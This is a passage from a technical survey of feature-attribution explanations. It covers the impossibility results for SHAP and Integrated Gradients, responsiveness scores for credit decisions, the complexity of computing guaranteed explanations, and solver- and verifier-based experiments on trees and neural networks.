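Scores can often have the wrong sign even for simple polynomials chosen at random, not just in the worst case. Let f(z) = az + bz², where a and b are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The instance is z = 1, and the baseline has mean 0 and variance 1. The score is f(1) minus the average output, which is (a + b) − b = a. The slope at the instance is a + 2b. The score and the slope have opposite signs when b has the opposite sign to a and is more than half as large in absolute value. These conditions are independent and have probabilities 1/2 and 3/4, so the score has the wrong sign in 3/8 of cases.

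### Why the gradient can pass

The plain gradient is not complete, and changes far from the instance do not affect it, so the construction does not work against it. The gradient is 2 at bank A and −1 at bank B. For any smooth model with a nonzero slope at the instance, the sign of the gradient gives the correct direction within some neighbourhood of the instance. Complete and linear scores can fail however small the neighbourhood is, because the compensating changes only have to lie outside it.

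But the user has to know how small a change must be for the gradient to be reliable. Suppose that the slope at Alice's income is 2 points per thousand and changes by at most 0.1 for each thousand. Then it stays positive for the next 20 thousand, and any raise up to that amount must help. Without such a limit, the slope could turn negative almost immediately. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative about other inputs if the model may be any differentiable function, even if its steepness is limited. Gradients become informative if the rate at which the slope changes is also limited. This is compatible with the result of Bilodeau and colleagues, because each smooth model has a neighbourhood in which its gradient is reliable, but no single size of neighbourhood works for all smooth models.

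### Experiments on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran such tests on networks trained on real tabular and image datasets, and checked the answers against the networks' behaviour. Tests using SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance. Methods that examine only the model's behaviour near the instance did better on simple tabular data, but on images every method performed close to chance.

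The tabular results fit the theory well. These networks came from ordinary training, so SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail on models that aren't artificial. The image results need a further explanation, because the theorem does not cover local methods. A likely one is that the gradient of an image network changes very quickly between slightly different pictures. Günther and colleagues cite earlier findings that the gradients of ordinary image classifiers are often noisy, while those of networks trained to resist small alterations are often recognisable to people.

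### What the theorem leaves standing

The theorem does not show that the scores are wrong, since at both banks Alice has 40 points fewer than the average applicant and her income accounts for all of them. Integrated Gradients is meant to capture such differences, which the gradient misses when, for example, the output has levelled off at the instance. A method that reports the whole difference from a distant baseline cannot also describe only how the model behaves near the instance, and "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", which introduced Integrated Gradients, did not claim that it would.

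But users do read scores this way. Günther and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses SHAP scores to judge how a patient would fare if someone acted on the highlighted feature. The score is a correct answer to a different question, but that doesn't help such a reader.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear, but they don't guarantee that their scores help with the user's task. Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, even though these two methods satisfy both completeness and linearity.

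Another limit is that the test uses the scores for only one instance. If Alice also had the scores of someone with an income of 25 thousand, she could tell the banks apart, because that person's income scores −30 at bank A and −45 at bank B. But the second score helps here only by revealing a second prediction, because the difference between the two scores equals the difference in points.

### From one question to any question

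The broadest follow-up is by Günther and colleagues, who replace the single yes-or-no question with all questions about the model's outputs. Their criterion, that an explanation must narrow down how the model could treat other applicants, refers to finite groups of applicants. For some such groups, the explanation must rule out a pattern of predictions that Alice's result alone left open. (Strictly, these groups must have a positive probability of occurring in a random sample.)

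SHAP scores fail this test for decision trees of unlimited depth. Interventional SHAP depends only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with the instance. If the features are continuous, other applicants almost never share an exact value with Alice. A deep enough tree can put a tiny box around each of them and give them any predictions without changing Alice's scores. The same is true of additive models built from deep trees, even though SHAP correctly recovers what each part contributes to Alice's prediction. A tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ leaves, so it can isolate only a limited number of applicants, and the scores are informative for such trees.

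Any finite number of explanations remains uninformative in the same way. This seems to contradict the common practice of averaging SHAP scores over many instances to learn about a model as a whole. Analysts often drop features whose average absolute score is small. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a model on ring-shaped data in which a feature scores zero at every point of the ring, although the output clearly depends on that feature. The model's outputs away from the ring, where no data exist, cancel the feature's effect.

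Their remedy is to compute scores for all combinations of the values that each feature takes separately, including combinations that never occur. They prove that a feature scores zero on all of these combinations exactly when the model's output on them does not depend on that feature. For real data, it is enough to shuffle each column of the table independently before running KernelSHAP, the usual approximation. A small average score then means that the feature has only a small effect. These results are compatible with the negative result because the exact theorem uses the scores at every point, of which there may be infinitely many, and the practical version concerns a feature's overall effect instead of the prediction for any particular person.

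Günther and colleagues require an explanation to exclude models with certainty. They leave to future work the case of a user who thinks wildly irregular models are unlikely and might therefore still draw probable conclusions from a score. They also say that uninformative explanations can be useful heuristics, for example when a developer is looking for bugs.

Explanations with guarantees are more informative than scores in this framework. Anchors are rules such as "income between 15 and 25 thousand", together with the proportion of matching inputs that get the same class. An anchor is informative if that proportion is exactly 100%, because it then fixes the class of every input that matches the rule. Anchors below 100% are uninformative for trees of unlimited depth. A counterfactual is also informative if it is provably the closest input with a different class, since every closer input must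 then share the instance's class, but practical search methods do not prove that a counterfactual is the closest.

The same reasoning applies to abductive explanations. If income is continuous, "an income of exactly 20 thousand guarantees refusal" covers almost nobody else, so it is uninformative by this standard. The inflated version, "an income below 30 thousand guarantees refusal", is informative because it covers a range of incomes.

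### Methods that give up an axiom

Some researchers have responded by designing scores to which the theorem does not apply. *Prospector Heads* (2024) cites the theorem as a main motivation for a method that is neither complete nor linear. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls completeness overly restrictive and keeps only linearity. It defines explanations for indicator functions, which are 1 inside a region and 0 outside, and adds them up to explain more complicated models. Scores that avoid the theorem's conditions can still be uninformative. Günther and colleagues show this for gradients and ordinary counterfactuals, neither of which is complete.

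*VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) keeps Shapley's formula but changes the value function. It varies the unknown features randomly around the instance and measures the output's variance. A feature is important if fixing its value greatly reduces that variance. The researchers report that the method outperforms SHAP and LIME on synthetic and real data.

The scores mostly reflect the model's behaviour near the instance, but because they are based on variance, they don't show whether increasing a feature raises or lowers the model's output. For a linear model with weight w on a feature, the score is −w² times the variance of the random changes. A bank that adds two points per thousand of income and a bank that subtracts two would therefore give income the same score. An auditor could use the score to check whether the model responds to a feature locally, but Alice could not use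 it to learn whether a higher income would help her.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task first and then running the model on relevant inputs. To find out whether a raise of up to 5 thousand would help Alice, the bank can compute her points at 21, 22, 23, 24 and 25 thousand. They prove that this approach can answer such questions reliably with enough queries, but the number of queries may grow exponentially. Testing five values of one feature takes five runs, while testing every combination of five values for ten features takes nearly 10 million. The user also needs access to the model, which a bank or an auditor may have but a refused applicant normally does not.

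In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) turned this idea into a method for credit decisions. A feature's responsiveness is the proportion of possible changes to it that would lead to approval. In one of their examples, an applicant has three loans and no guarantor. Having two loans or none would lead to approval but having one would not, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor would lead to approval, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant cannot change it.

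Cheon and colleagues compared this with lists of the four features that SHAP or LIME scored highest. These lists resemble the ones that lenders send to refused applicants. The table shows the results for logistic regression, a simple model with one weight per feature.

| Refused applicants (%) | FICO home-equity data | German credit data | Give Me Some Credit data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could be approved by changing one feature | 41.0 | 74.2 | 72.4 |
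| SHAP's list includes such a feature | 22.7 | 0.0 | 53.2 |
| LIME's list includes such a feature | 7.3 | 8.3 | 34.5 |
| SHAP's list, changeable features only | 29.7 | 34.9 | 66.9 |

No list of this kind can do better than the top row. In the FICO data, SHAP's lists contained no helpful feature for 77.3% of refused applicants, but for 59% no such feature existed. SHAP's lists therefore contained a helpful feature for a little over half of the applicants whom a list could have helped. In the German data, they contained one for none of these applicants.

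The lists fail because people cannot change many of the high-scoring features, such as age, or cannot change them by enough. Removing the unchangeable features helps considerably, as the last row shows. Cheon and colleagues cite the impossibility theorem as one reason for such failures, but it cannot explain these. In logistic regression each feature always pushes the output in the same direction, so the user can rule out models like bank B's.

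More flexible models have the additional problem that the theorem describes. In a model built from many decision trees, one applicant earning 4,100 dollars a month could get approved by changing their income only if it fell by at least 581 dollars. Another was using 99% of their available credit and would be approved at 66% but not at 55%. A responsiveness score gives neither the direction nor the size of the change needed, so these applicants would need more information.

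Lists built from responsiveness scores contain only helpful features because of how the method chooses them. The method gives no list to people for whom no single change would work. In the FICO data, 22.2% of refused applicants had no route to approval, and Cheon and colleagues propose notifying developers or regulators about such cases. Another 36.8% would have to change two or more features together, and finding out which ones requires searching through combinations of changes.

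## Proofs about the cost of computing guaranteed explanations

A model with 100 yes-or-no features has about 10³⁰ possible inputs, far too many to check a guarantee by running the model on each. A faster method has to use the model's structure. Complexity theory, the study of how the time needed to solve a problem grows with its size, can show which models allow such a method.

### Four kinds of question

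A method runs in polynomial time if its running time is at most a fixed power of the size of its input, such as the square or the cube. Computer scientists regard such methods as efficient. Harder problems fall into several classes, and explanations provide an example of each, assuming that one run of the model is quick:

- NP: can changing at most k features alter the class? A single altered input proves a "yes".
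- coNP: is this set of features sufficient for the prediction? A single counterexample proves a "no".
- Σ₂ᵖ, at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy: is there a sufficient set of at most k features? Even someone who guesses the right set still has to solve a coNP problem to confirm it.
- #P: how many of the inputs with these feature values get the same class?

A problem is hard for a class if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, so NP-hardness means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP.

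| Model | One AXp | Smallest AXp | One CXp | Exact SHAP scores, independent features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | polynomial | NP-hard | polynomial | polynomial |
| Linear classifier | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial for points, #P-hard for classes |
| Monotonic classifier | polynomial | NP-hard | polynomial | #P-hard |
| Tree ensemble | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard | polynomial for sums and averages, #P-hard for votes |
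| Neural network | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-hard | NP-hard | #P-hard |

(In a monotonic classifier, raising a feature never lowers the class. The AXp and CXp entries for ensembles assume that the trees vote.)

The deletion algorithm tests sufficiency once per feature, so the time needed to find one AXp depends on how long that test takes. For a decision tree, the test removes every branch that contradicts the fixed values and checks whether all the remaining leaves have the same class. For a monotonic classifier that approved the applicant, the test sets all the free features to their lowest values and runs the model once. Finding a CXp uses the same test, applied to the features that stay fixed.

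Neural networks are harder because they can compute any logical formula. To check whether a formula is always true, one can first test it on any single input. If it is false there, it is not always true. If it is true there, one can find an AXp for the corresponding network's prediction on that input. This AXp is empty if the formula is always true and contains at least one feature otherwise. Finding an AXp therefore settles whether the formula is always true, a coNP-complete problem.

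A majority vote among decision trees can be just as hard to analyze. A formula made of m conditions such as "a or b or not c", all of which must hold, can be turned into an ensemble with one small tree to check each condition and m − 1 trees that always vote "no". The majority votes "yes" exactly when every condition holds, so deciding whether the ensemble ever outputs "yes" is the satisfiability problem, the standard NP-complete problem.

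*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) studies when explanations of ensembles can be computed efficiently. Small trees are not enough, since each tree in the construction above tests only three features. Having few trees does help, because a program can check every combination of their leaves. Three trees with 100 leaves each have at most a million combinations. But having few members does not help if they are linear models. Suppose one model votes "yes" when the features total 50 points or more, another when they total 50 or fewer, and a third never does. The majority votes "yes" only when the total is exactly 50, and deciding whether any combination of features adds up to a given total is NP-complete.

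### An easy case: the smallest explanation of a linear classifier

Suppose a lender gives 6 points for a house, 5 for a permanent job, 3 for a guarantor and 2 for savings, and approves anyone with at least 10. An applicant with all four has 16 points, 6 more than necessary. An explanation must guarantee approval for anyone with the features it lists, even if they have none of the others. A set of features is therefore sufficient exactly when the features outside it are worth at most 6 points in total.

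One can leave out the most features by starting with those worth the fewest points. Savings and the guarantor are worth 5 points together, but the three features worth least total 10, which is too many to leave out. The smallest AXp is therefore {house, job}. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) prove in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that this method works for every linear classifier with yes-or-no features. Most of the computation is sorting the features. Deletion can return a larger AXp. If it tries removing the house first, it returns {job, guarantor, savings}.

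Counting is much harder, even for this kind of model. The lender would approve 6 of the 16 possible applicants, but sorting the features does not help find that number. Barceló and colleagues prove that counting is #P-complete for linear classifiers. The difficulty comes from weights with many digits. If the weights are small whole numbers, a program can count efficiently by adding one feature at a time and recording how many combinations reach each total. An efficient method can also approximate the count closely for any weights. For neural networks, counting remains #P-complete even with small whole-number weights, and under standard assumptions no such approximation exists.

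These results matter for probabilistic AXps, which can be shorter because they require only that a proportion δ of the matching inputs get the same class. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) relates such counts to the δ-relevant sets that Wäldchen and co-authors studied in 2021. A fast test for every threshold δ could be used to find the exact count by binary search, so testing thresholds is as hard as counting. For a linear classifier, checking that a set of features guarantees the prediction with certainty is therefore easy, but checking that it does so with a given probability is hard in general.

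### A hard case: covering every corridor

Suppose a program checks whether a building's cameras cover all its corridors. Each junction has one camera, and a corridor is covered if the camera at either end is on. If xᵤ = 1 means that camera u is on, the program computes

κ = ⋀ (xᵤ ∨ xᵥ), over all corridors between junctions u and v.

When all the cameras are off, κ is 0. The smallest CXp is the smallest set of cameras that would cover every corridor if switched on. Finding such a set for an arbitrary map is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete.

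A neural network with one hidden layer can compute the same rule. ReLU(1 − xᵤ − xᵥ) is 1 if both cameras are off and 0 otherwise, so the sum of these terms over all corridors is 0 exactly when every corridor is covered. A polynomial-time method for finding a network's smallest CXp would therefore solve the vertex cover problem in polynomial time for any map. Barceló and colleagues use this reduction to prove that deciding whether a network has a CXp of at most a given size is NP-complete.

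The rule can also be used to show that finding a smallest AXp is NP-hard for monotonic classifiers. κ is monotonic because switching on a camera never uncovers a corridor. When all the cameras are on, κ is 1, and a set of cameras guarantees this exactly when it covers every corridor by itself. A smallest AXp is therefore again a smallest vertex cover. Finding one AXp remains easy, but it may be far from the smallest. For example, if ten corridors meet at a central junction, the central camera alone is enough. But if deletion starts by removing this camera, it returns the ten cameras at the other ends.

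Decision trees have a similar gap. For each leaf with a different class, the features whose values would have to change for the instance to reach that leaf form a candidate CXp. Every CXp is one of these candidates, so a program can list all the CXps in polynomial time. By the hitting-set duality, a smallest AXp is a smallest set that contains at least one feature from each CXp. Finding such a set is hard in general, and Barceló and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete even when the CXps come from a decision tree. For networks, there are also exponentially many sets to consider, and checking even one of them is coNP-complete.

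### When SHAP scores are easy to compute

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proved that if the features are independent, computing SHAP scores and computing the model's average output are equally hard, up to a polynomial factor. One direction follows from completeness, because the average output equals the prediction minus the sum of the scores.

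The other direction is more surprising, since the Shapley formula covers exponentially many coalitions. But its weights depend only on a coalition's size, so it is enough to know the total value of all coalitions of each size. Choose a positive number z. For each of n features independently, use the instance's value with probability z/(1 + z) and otherwise draw a random value. If E_z is the model's average output under this procedure, then

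(1 + z)ⁿ × E_z = V₀ + V₁z + V₂z² + … + Vₙzⁿ,

where V_k is the sum of v(S) over all sets S of k features. Computing E_z for n + 1 different values of z gives n + 1 linear equations, which determine the n + 1 unknown totals. To score another feature, one does this twice, first with that feature at the instance's value and then with it random.

Average outputs are easy to compute for decision trees, for linear models that return points, and for sums or averages of trees. Logistic regression is one of the simplest models in use, but computing its average output is #P-hard when it returns a probability, even if all inputs are equally likely.

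Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that when features are not independent, conditional SHAP scores can be hard to compute even for a model that just returns the value of one feature. The problem is #P-hard when the distribution is a table of data. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, show that the difficulty also depends on the value function. For decision trees with the same kind of distribution, conditional scores are NP-hard to compute, but interventional and single-baseline scores take polynomial time. The popular programs TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP typically compute interventional scores. For neural networks and voting ensembles, Marzouk and colleagues prove that even single-baseline scores are hard to compute.

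*On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) shows that SHAP scores can be hard even to approximate. It considers rules that accept an input if it meets all the conditions on at least one of several lists. An efficient randomised method can estimate the number of inputs such a rule accepts to within any chosen percentage. Under standard assumptions, no such method exists for the SHAP scores, even if each list has at most two conditions and no condition is negative. Under the same assumptions, no efficient method can reliably tell, for every such rule, which of two features has the higher score.

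These results concern relative error. Random sampling can still estimate each score to within a small absolute error, such as 0.01, because every contribution lies between −1 and 1. That is enough to identify features with large scores, but not to rank features with nearly equal scores or to determine the sign of a score close to zero.

### Networks designed to be easier to explain

A neural additive model gives each feature its own small network and adds up their outputs. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find a smallest AXp for such a model, with a guarantee that covers inputs within a chosen distance of the instance. As with the lender's points, the method estimates for each feature how far the total could fall if that feature varied, ranks the features by this loss, and leaves out those with the smallest.

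The losses are harder to find than in a linear model because a small network's output can drop anywhere between two sampled points. The method uses a verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's output, and refines the bounds only until the ranking is clear. A binary search then finds how many features to keep, so the number of further verifier calls grows with the logarithm of the number of features. The ranking step needs separate calls for each feature, so a later paper describes the total number of calls as linear.

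*Additive Models Explained* (2025) analyzes the computational complexity of explaining additive models, which add up a separate term for each feature. When the features are binary, an additive model is linear, so its exact SHAP scores are easy to compute for the total but #P-hard to compute for the class predicted from that total.

The later paper, *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* by Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), allows each part of the model to depend on several features. It proves that finding a smallest AXp is then Σ₂ᵖ-hard, as for unrestricted networks, even if the number of features per part is capped. Under standard assumptions, this means that a polynomial number of verifier calls is not enough in the worst case. Refaeli and colleagues conclude that exponentially many are required, but this does not follow, because some functions grow faster than any polynomial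 and more slowly than an exponential.

Strengthening the guarantee makes an efficient search possible again. For example, a model might add two parts that share the feature x₂ and approve totals of at least zero. If x₂ is 0, the parts contribute −2 and 3, and if it is 1, they contribute 3 and −2. The total is 1 either way, so an explanation can leave x₂ out. The stronger guarantee, called strong sufficiency, lets each part use its own value of x₂. Both could then contribute −2, for a total of −4, so the explanation must include x₂. Strongly sufficient sets always guarantee the prediction, but they may contain features that an ordinary AXp would not need. In return, the verifier can examine each part separately, and an optimisation program can combine the results. Another tractable case keeps the ordinary guarantee but requires that the parts overlap very little.

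### One decision or the whole model

Bassan, Amir and Katz show that whether a whole model is harder to explain than one decision depends on the model. They define a global sufficient set as a set of features that determines the class whatever values those features take.

| Model | Smallest sufficient set for one decision | Smallest global sufficient set |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | NP-complete | polynomial |
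| Linear classifier | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

An instance can have exponentially many AXps, but a model has only one minimal global sufficient set, which consists of every feature that can affect the class. Finding it therefore requires no search among alternatives. The global question is easier for trees and networks partly because its answer contains less information. It identifies which features the model uses but not which combinations of values lead to approval.

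Linear classifiers are the exception because a feature with a nonzero weight may never affect a decision. If a lender gives 6, 4 and 1 points for three features and requires 10, the first two features add up to 0, 4, 6 or 10 points, so the 1 point from the third never changes the decision. With many features, checking whether some total of the others falls just short of the threshold is as hard as the problem of reaching exactly 50 points.

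Bassan and colleagues also report that, for decision trees, checking whether a feature is irrelevant to one decision is harder than checking whether it never affects the model's output. They prove this for free binary decision diagrams, a broader class in which different branches can merge. The result does not carry over to ordinary trees, because a feature is relevant exactly when it occurs in a CXp, and Marques-Silva's 2026 overview notes that a program can list all of a tree's CXps in polynomial time.

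### Does a low cost make a model interpretable?

Barceló and colleagues proposed comparing models by the computational complexity of answering questions about them. For a given question, one class of models is more "c-interpretable" than another if the question belongs to a lower complexity class for the first. By this measure, trees are more interpretable than neural networks on all the questions they studied, and linear classifiers are more interpretable than neural networks on most of them. Neither trees nor linear classifiers are more interpretable overall, because finding smallest AXps is easier for linear classifiers and counting is easier for trees.

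Explaining networks with only a few layers is already hard under the usual complexity classes, so their comparison of shallow and deep networks required finer distinctions. They measured how the computation needed to find a change to at most k features grows when k is small. On this measure, networks with 6 layers are more interpretable than networks with 36, provided that the weights do not have too many digits and a certain hierarchy of complexity classes does not collapse.

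These results match common opinion, which is some evidence that computational complexity captures part of what people mean by interpretability. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that it is the definitive measure. One reason for caution is that the complexity depends on how the model is written down, even though the explanations do not. If the model is written as a table that lists the class of every possible input, all these questions are easy to answer relative to the table's size. But for 40 yes-or-no features the table would have more than a trillion rows, and nobody would call it interpretable.

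Hardness results describe the worst case. In a survey, Marques-Silva objects to treating NP-hard problems as practically unsolvable, because modern solvers routinely handle logical formulas with millions of variables. Experiments are needed to determine whether they can handle a particular trained model.

A path in a decision tree can contain any number of redundant conditions, even though people often call trees interpretable because a reader can follow the path to a decision. Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least one of 20 qualifications, and its tree checks them in order. An applicant who has only the last one follows a path with 20 conditions. The only AXp is the last qualification, so the other 19 conditions are redundant. A better tree would not solve the problem, because any tree for this rule must check all 20 qualifications before it can refuse someone.

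Marques-Silva equates interpretability with short explanations that contain nothing unnecessary, and concludes in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* that decision trees fail this standard. The objection applies to reading a tree's path as the explanation. It applies less to measuring interpretability by computational complexity, since a program can remove the path's redundant conditions in polynomial time.

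Explanation length is a more serious problem for the measure. If the same lender considered 200 qualifications and refused someone who had none, the only AXp, and therefore the smallest guaranteed explanation, would list all 200 as missing. A computer could produce that list almost instantly. The applicant would learn more from the CXps, which each contain one qualification, because together they show that any one of the 200 would have been enough.

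## Computational experiments: guaranteed explanations on trained models

Because hardness proofs concern only the worst case, researchers have run solvers on trained models to see how practical it is to compute explanations that meet the logical definitions. They have also used the solvers to check explanations from other tools.

### Popular explainers checked by logic

A solver can check with one query whether the features in an explanation guarantee the prediction, and it returns a counterexample if they do not. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, give an example from a dataset of zoo animals. A small model classified a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchor's explanation was that the animal has no hair, milk, teeth or fins. The toad in the same dataset also fits this explanation, but the model classifies it as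 an amphibian. A guaranteed explanation is that the pit viper has a backbone and a tail but no legs, feathers, milk or fins.

The main experiment used gradient-boosted trees trained on five datasets, with 50 trees per class and a depth of 3. The number of features LIME returns must be set in advance, so it was set to the size of an AXp for the same instance.

| Dataset (number of features) | LIME's explanation not sufficient | Anchor's explanation not sufficient | Average length, Anchor | Average length, AXp |
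|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income (12) | 61.3% | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending (9) | 24.0% | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism (15) | 94.1% | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS (11) | 71.9% | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit (21) | 85.3% | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

Anchor did well on the lending data, where one or two features are usually enough to guarantee the prediction. On the German data, a guarantee requires nine features on average, but Anchor typically returned two. For COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, 20.6% of LIME's explanations guaranteed the prediction but included unnecessary features.

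The test behind these percentages is harsh, because one counterexample anywhere in the feature space counts as a failure, even if it describes a person who could not exist. Anchor aims only for a rule that holds for a high proportion of inputs, and LIME describes the model near the instance. Still, the experiment shows that users should not read either output as a guarantee. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, which also covered SHAP, reached a similar conclusion.

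The solver can also repair a faulty explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues ran the deletion algorithm on the features outside the explanation first, to keep as many of the original features as possible. The repair took less than half a second on average for four of the datasets and 8 seconds for the German data. Finding a smallest AXp for the German data took 63 seconds.

In 2018, Adebayo and co-authors introduced a test that takes less computation and needs no solver. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers and compared the saliency maps before and after. A map that hardly changes cannot depend much on what the network learned. Guided backpropagation, which also violates sensitivity (a), did badly. Passing the test proves little, because a method that returned random noise would pass too.

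### Tree ensembles

To find an AXp for a refusal, a program gives the solver hard constraints, which must hold, and soft constraints, which it may drop. The hard constraints describe the model and require it to output a class other than "refused". The soft constraints state that each feature has the applicant's value. The hard and soft constraints contradict each other because the model refuses this applicant. As Marques-Silva explains, a minimal set of soft constraints that contradicts the hard ones is an AXp, and a minimal set of soft constraints whose removal ends the contradiction is a CXp. Researchers could therefore find and list explanations by directly applying existing efficient algorithms for both kinds of set.

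For boosted trees, the hard constraints include one for each path through each tree. In the zoo model, for example, one tree gives the class "mammal" a score of 0.3615 if the animal produces milk and −0.0537 otherwise. Further constraints add up the scores for each class and require a class other than the predicted one to score highest. No other class can score more than 0.2853 in this model, so "produces milk" is a complete AXp for a bear.

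A maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT) solver satisfies all the hard constraints and maximises the total weight of the soft constraints that hold. If the weights represent the trees' outputs, the solver can find which input with the fixed features gives a rival class its largest lead. If the rival does not win on that input, the fixed features rule it out. Marques-Silva reports that these solvers have made it possible to explain "fairly complex" ensembles, even though the problem is NP-hard.

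Deciding whether a feature is relevant is harder, because the program has to find an AXp that contains it. One approach writes the question as a single formula with both "for all" and "there exists". Another proposes a candidate set, checks it with an ordinary solver, and uses each failure to rule out further candidates. Marques-Silva reports that the second approach is orders of magnitude faster for random forests.

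### How a verifier checks a set of features

For neural networks, the corresponding tool is a verifier. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) describes a query as a network, a condition on its input and a condition on its output. To test whether a set S is sufficient, the input condition fixes the features in S at the instance's values, and the output condition requires a different class. S is sufficient if the verifier proves that no input meets both conditions.

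The difficulty comes from the ReLUs, each of which can be on or off. Suppose that only one feature x remains free, with values from −2 to 2, and that a lender's network approves the applicant when

s = 1 + ReLU(x) − 2 × ReLU(x − 1)

is positive. A verifier can begin by calculating a range for each part. ReLU(x) is between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x − 1) is between 0 and 1, so s is at least 1 + 0 − 2 = −1. This bound leaves a refusal possible, but it combines extremes that no single value of x produces. The verifier therefore splits the range at x = 1, where ReLU(x − 1) switches on. Below 1 that term is zero, so s is at least 1. Above 1 both ReLUs are on and s = 3 − x, which is again at least 1. Approval is certain, and the fixed features are sufficient.

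One split was enough here, but a network with k undecided ReLUs may need up to 2ᵏ cases. The deletion algorithm repeats this process for every feature.

Bassan and colleagues extend this method to controllers that make a series of decisions, such as a navigating robot's. A query about k decisions can use k linked copies of the network, which may increase the running time exponentially. Explaining each decision separately is faster but can include too many features. For example, if a feature cannot change between two steps, fixing it at the first step also fixes it at the second, so the explanation need not include it twice. Their incremental method checks the steps in order and accounts for such links without always using all k copies.

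### The first networks

In 2019, Ignatiev and colleagues presented the first experiments with AXps for networks, using a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. They encoded each ReLU with a yes-or-no variable that records whether it is on, and gave the constraints to an optimisation program. On 12 tabular datasets with 9 to 32 features, finding an AXp took less than a second on average. But the AXps were long, containing on average between 29% and 87% of the features, depending on the dataset. Smallest AXps were somewhat shorter, but for three datasets the program could not find them for all the instances within half an hour.

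One of the datasets records how members of the US Congress voted on 16 issues. For one Republican, four separately trained networks had AXps with three to five votes, whereas earlier researchers had found that a smallest explanation for a different type of classifier needed nine. The paper counts this as a success for its approach, but the explanations may be shorter only because the networks use less of the voting record than the other classifier did.

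Pictures were much harder to explain. For networks that distinguished two handwritten digits, an AXp took 53 seconds on average to compute and contained about 500 of the 784 pixels. The program found no smallest AXp within an hour. When the algorithm tried deleting pixels from the top left to the bottom right, most of the lower part of the picture stayed in the explanation because the algorithm reached it last. Ignatiev and colleagues acknowledge that this gives a user no reasonable hint about why the network chose that digit. Starting with the pixels furthest from the centre gave a more natural-looking explanation with the same guarantee.

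In 2026 Marques-Silva wrote that there had been "no observable improvements" on ordinary AXps for neural networks since these experiments.

### Guarantees within a distance

Most later work guarantees a network's prediction only within a chosen distance of the instance. A smaller distance leaves fewer ReLUs undecided, so the verifier has fewer cases to check. VeriX (Wu et al., 2023) uses deletion with this weaker guarantee, starting with the features to which the network is least sensitive. Its successor, VeriX+, tries to remove whole blocks of features with a single query.

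These methods protect the prediction against every other class, though some mistakes are worse than others. In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) note that mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign is more dangerous than mistaking it for a no-passing sign. Their method, ViTaX, lets the user choose the dangerous class and ranks the pixels by how strongly they could push the network towards it. It then finds the longest list of top-ranked pixels that can all change slightly without making that class more likely than the correct one.

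ViTaX highlights pixels that may change, whereas an AXp lists features that must stay fixed, so a user could easily misread one as the other. The basic guarantee also covers only the chosen alternative, so the same changes might still make the model classify the stop sign as a third sign.

Refaeli and colleagues measured how much the distance limit matters for additive networks whose parts each depend on one or two features. In most of their experiments, continuous features could change by up to a tenth of a standard deviation. If applicants' incomes had a standard deviation of $20,000, the guarantee would cover changes of up to $2,000. Because the allowed changes are so small, many predictions need no explanation. For a diabetes dataset with eight features, the smallest explanations had 0.62 features on average, so more than a third of them must have been empty.

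For a heart disease dataset with 13 features, they also let the continuous features take any value in the range of the training data, and the average explanation grew from about four features to eight. Their method, which uses the stronger guarantee called strong sufficiency, solved 60 of the 61 cases in an average of 5 minutes.

This is a partial exception to Marques-Silva's judgement. Even deletion with the ordinary guarantee finished for 51 of the 61 patients, though it took 47 minutes on average. With the paper's default layers, the model has about 14,500 hidden neurons, compared with at most 20 in the first experiments. But they are divided among 91 separate small networks whose outputs the model adds up, and a verifier can exploit that structure.

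### Networks made of small parts

The results are best when each part of the network depends on only one feature. Bassan and colleagues developed a method for neural additive models that finds a smallest explanation within a chosen distance. They compared it with deletion in two orders.

| Dataset | Smallest explanation | Deletion in a fixed order | Deletion ordered by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
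| Breast cancer | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.6 features, 635 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 features, 133 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
| FICO home equity | 5.6 features, 318 s | 15.6 features, 146 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

The method was faster on two of the three datasets, and on all three it found much shorter explanations than deletion in a fixed order. Deletion ordered by sensitivity did almost as well on the credit data but not on the other two, so a good order does not guarantee the smallest explanation.

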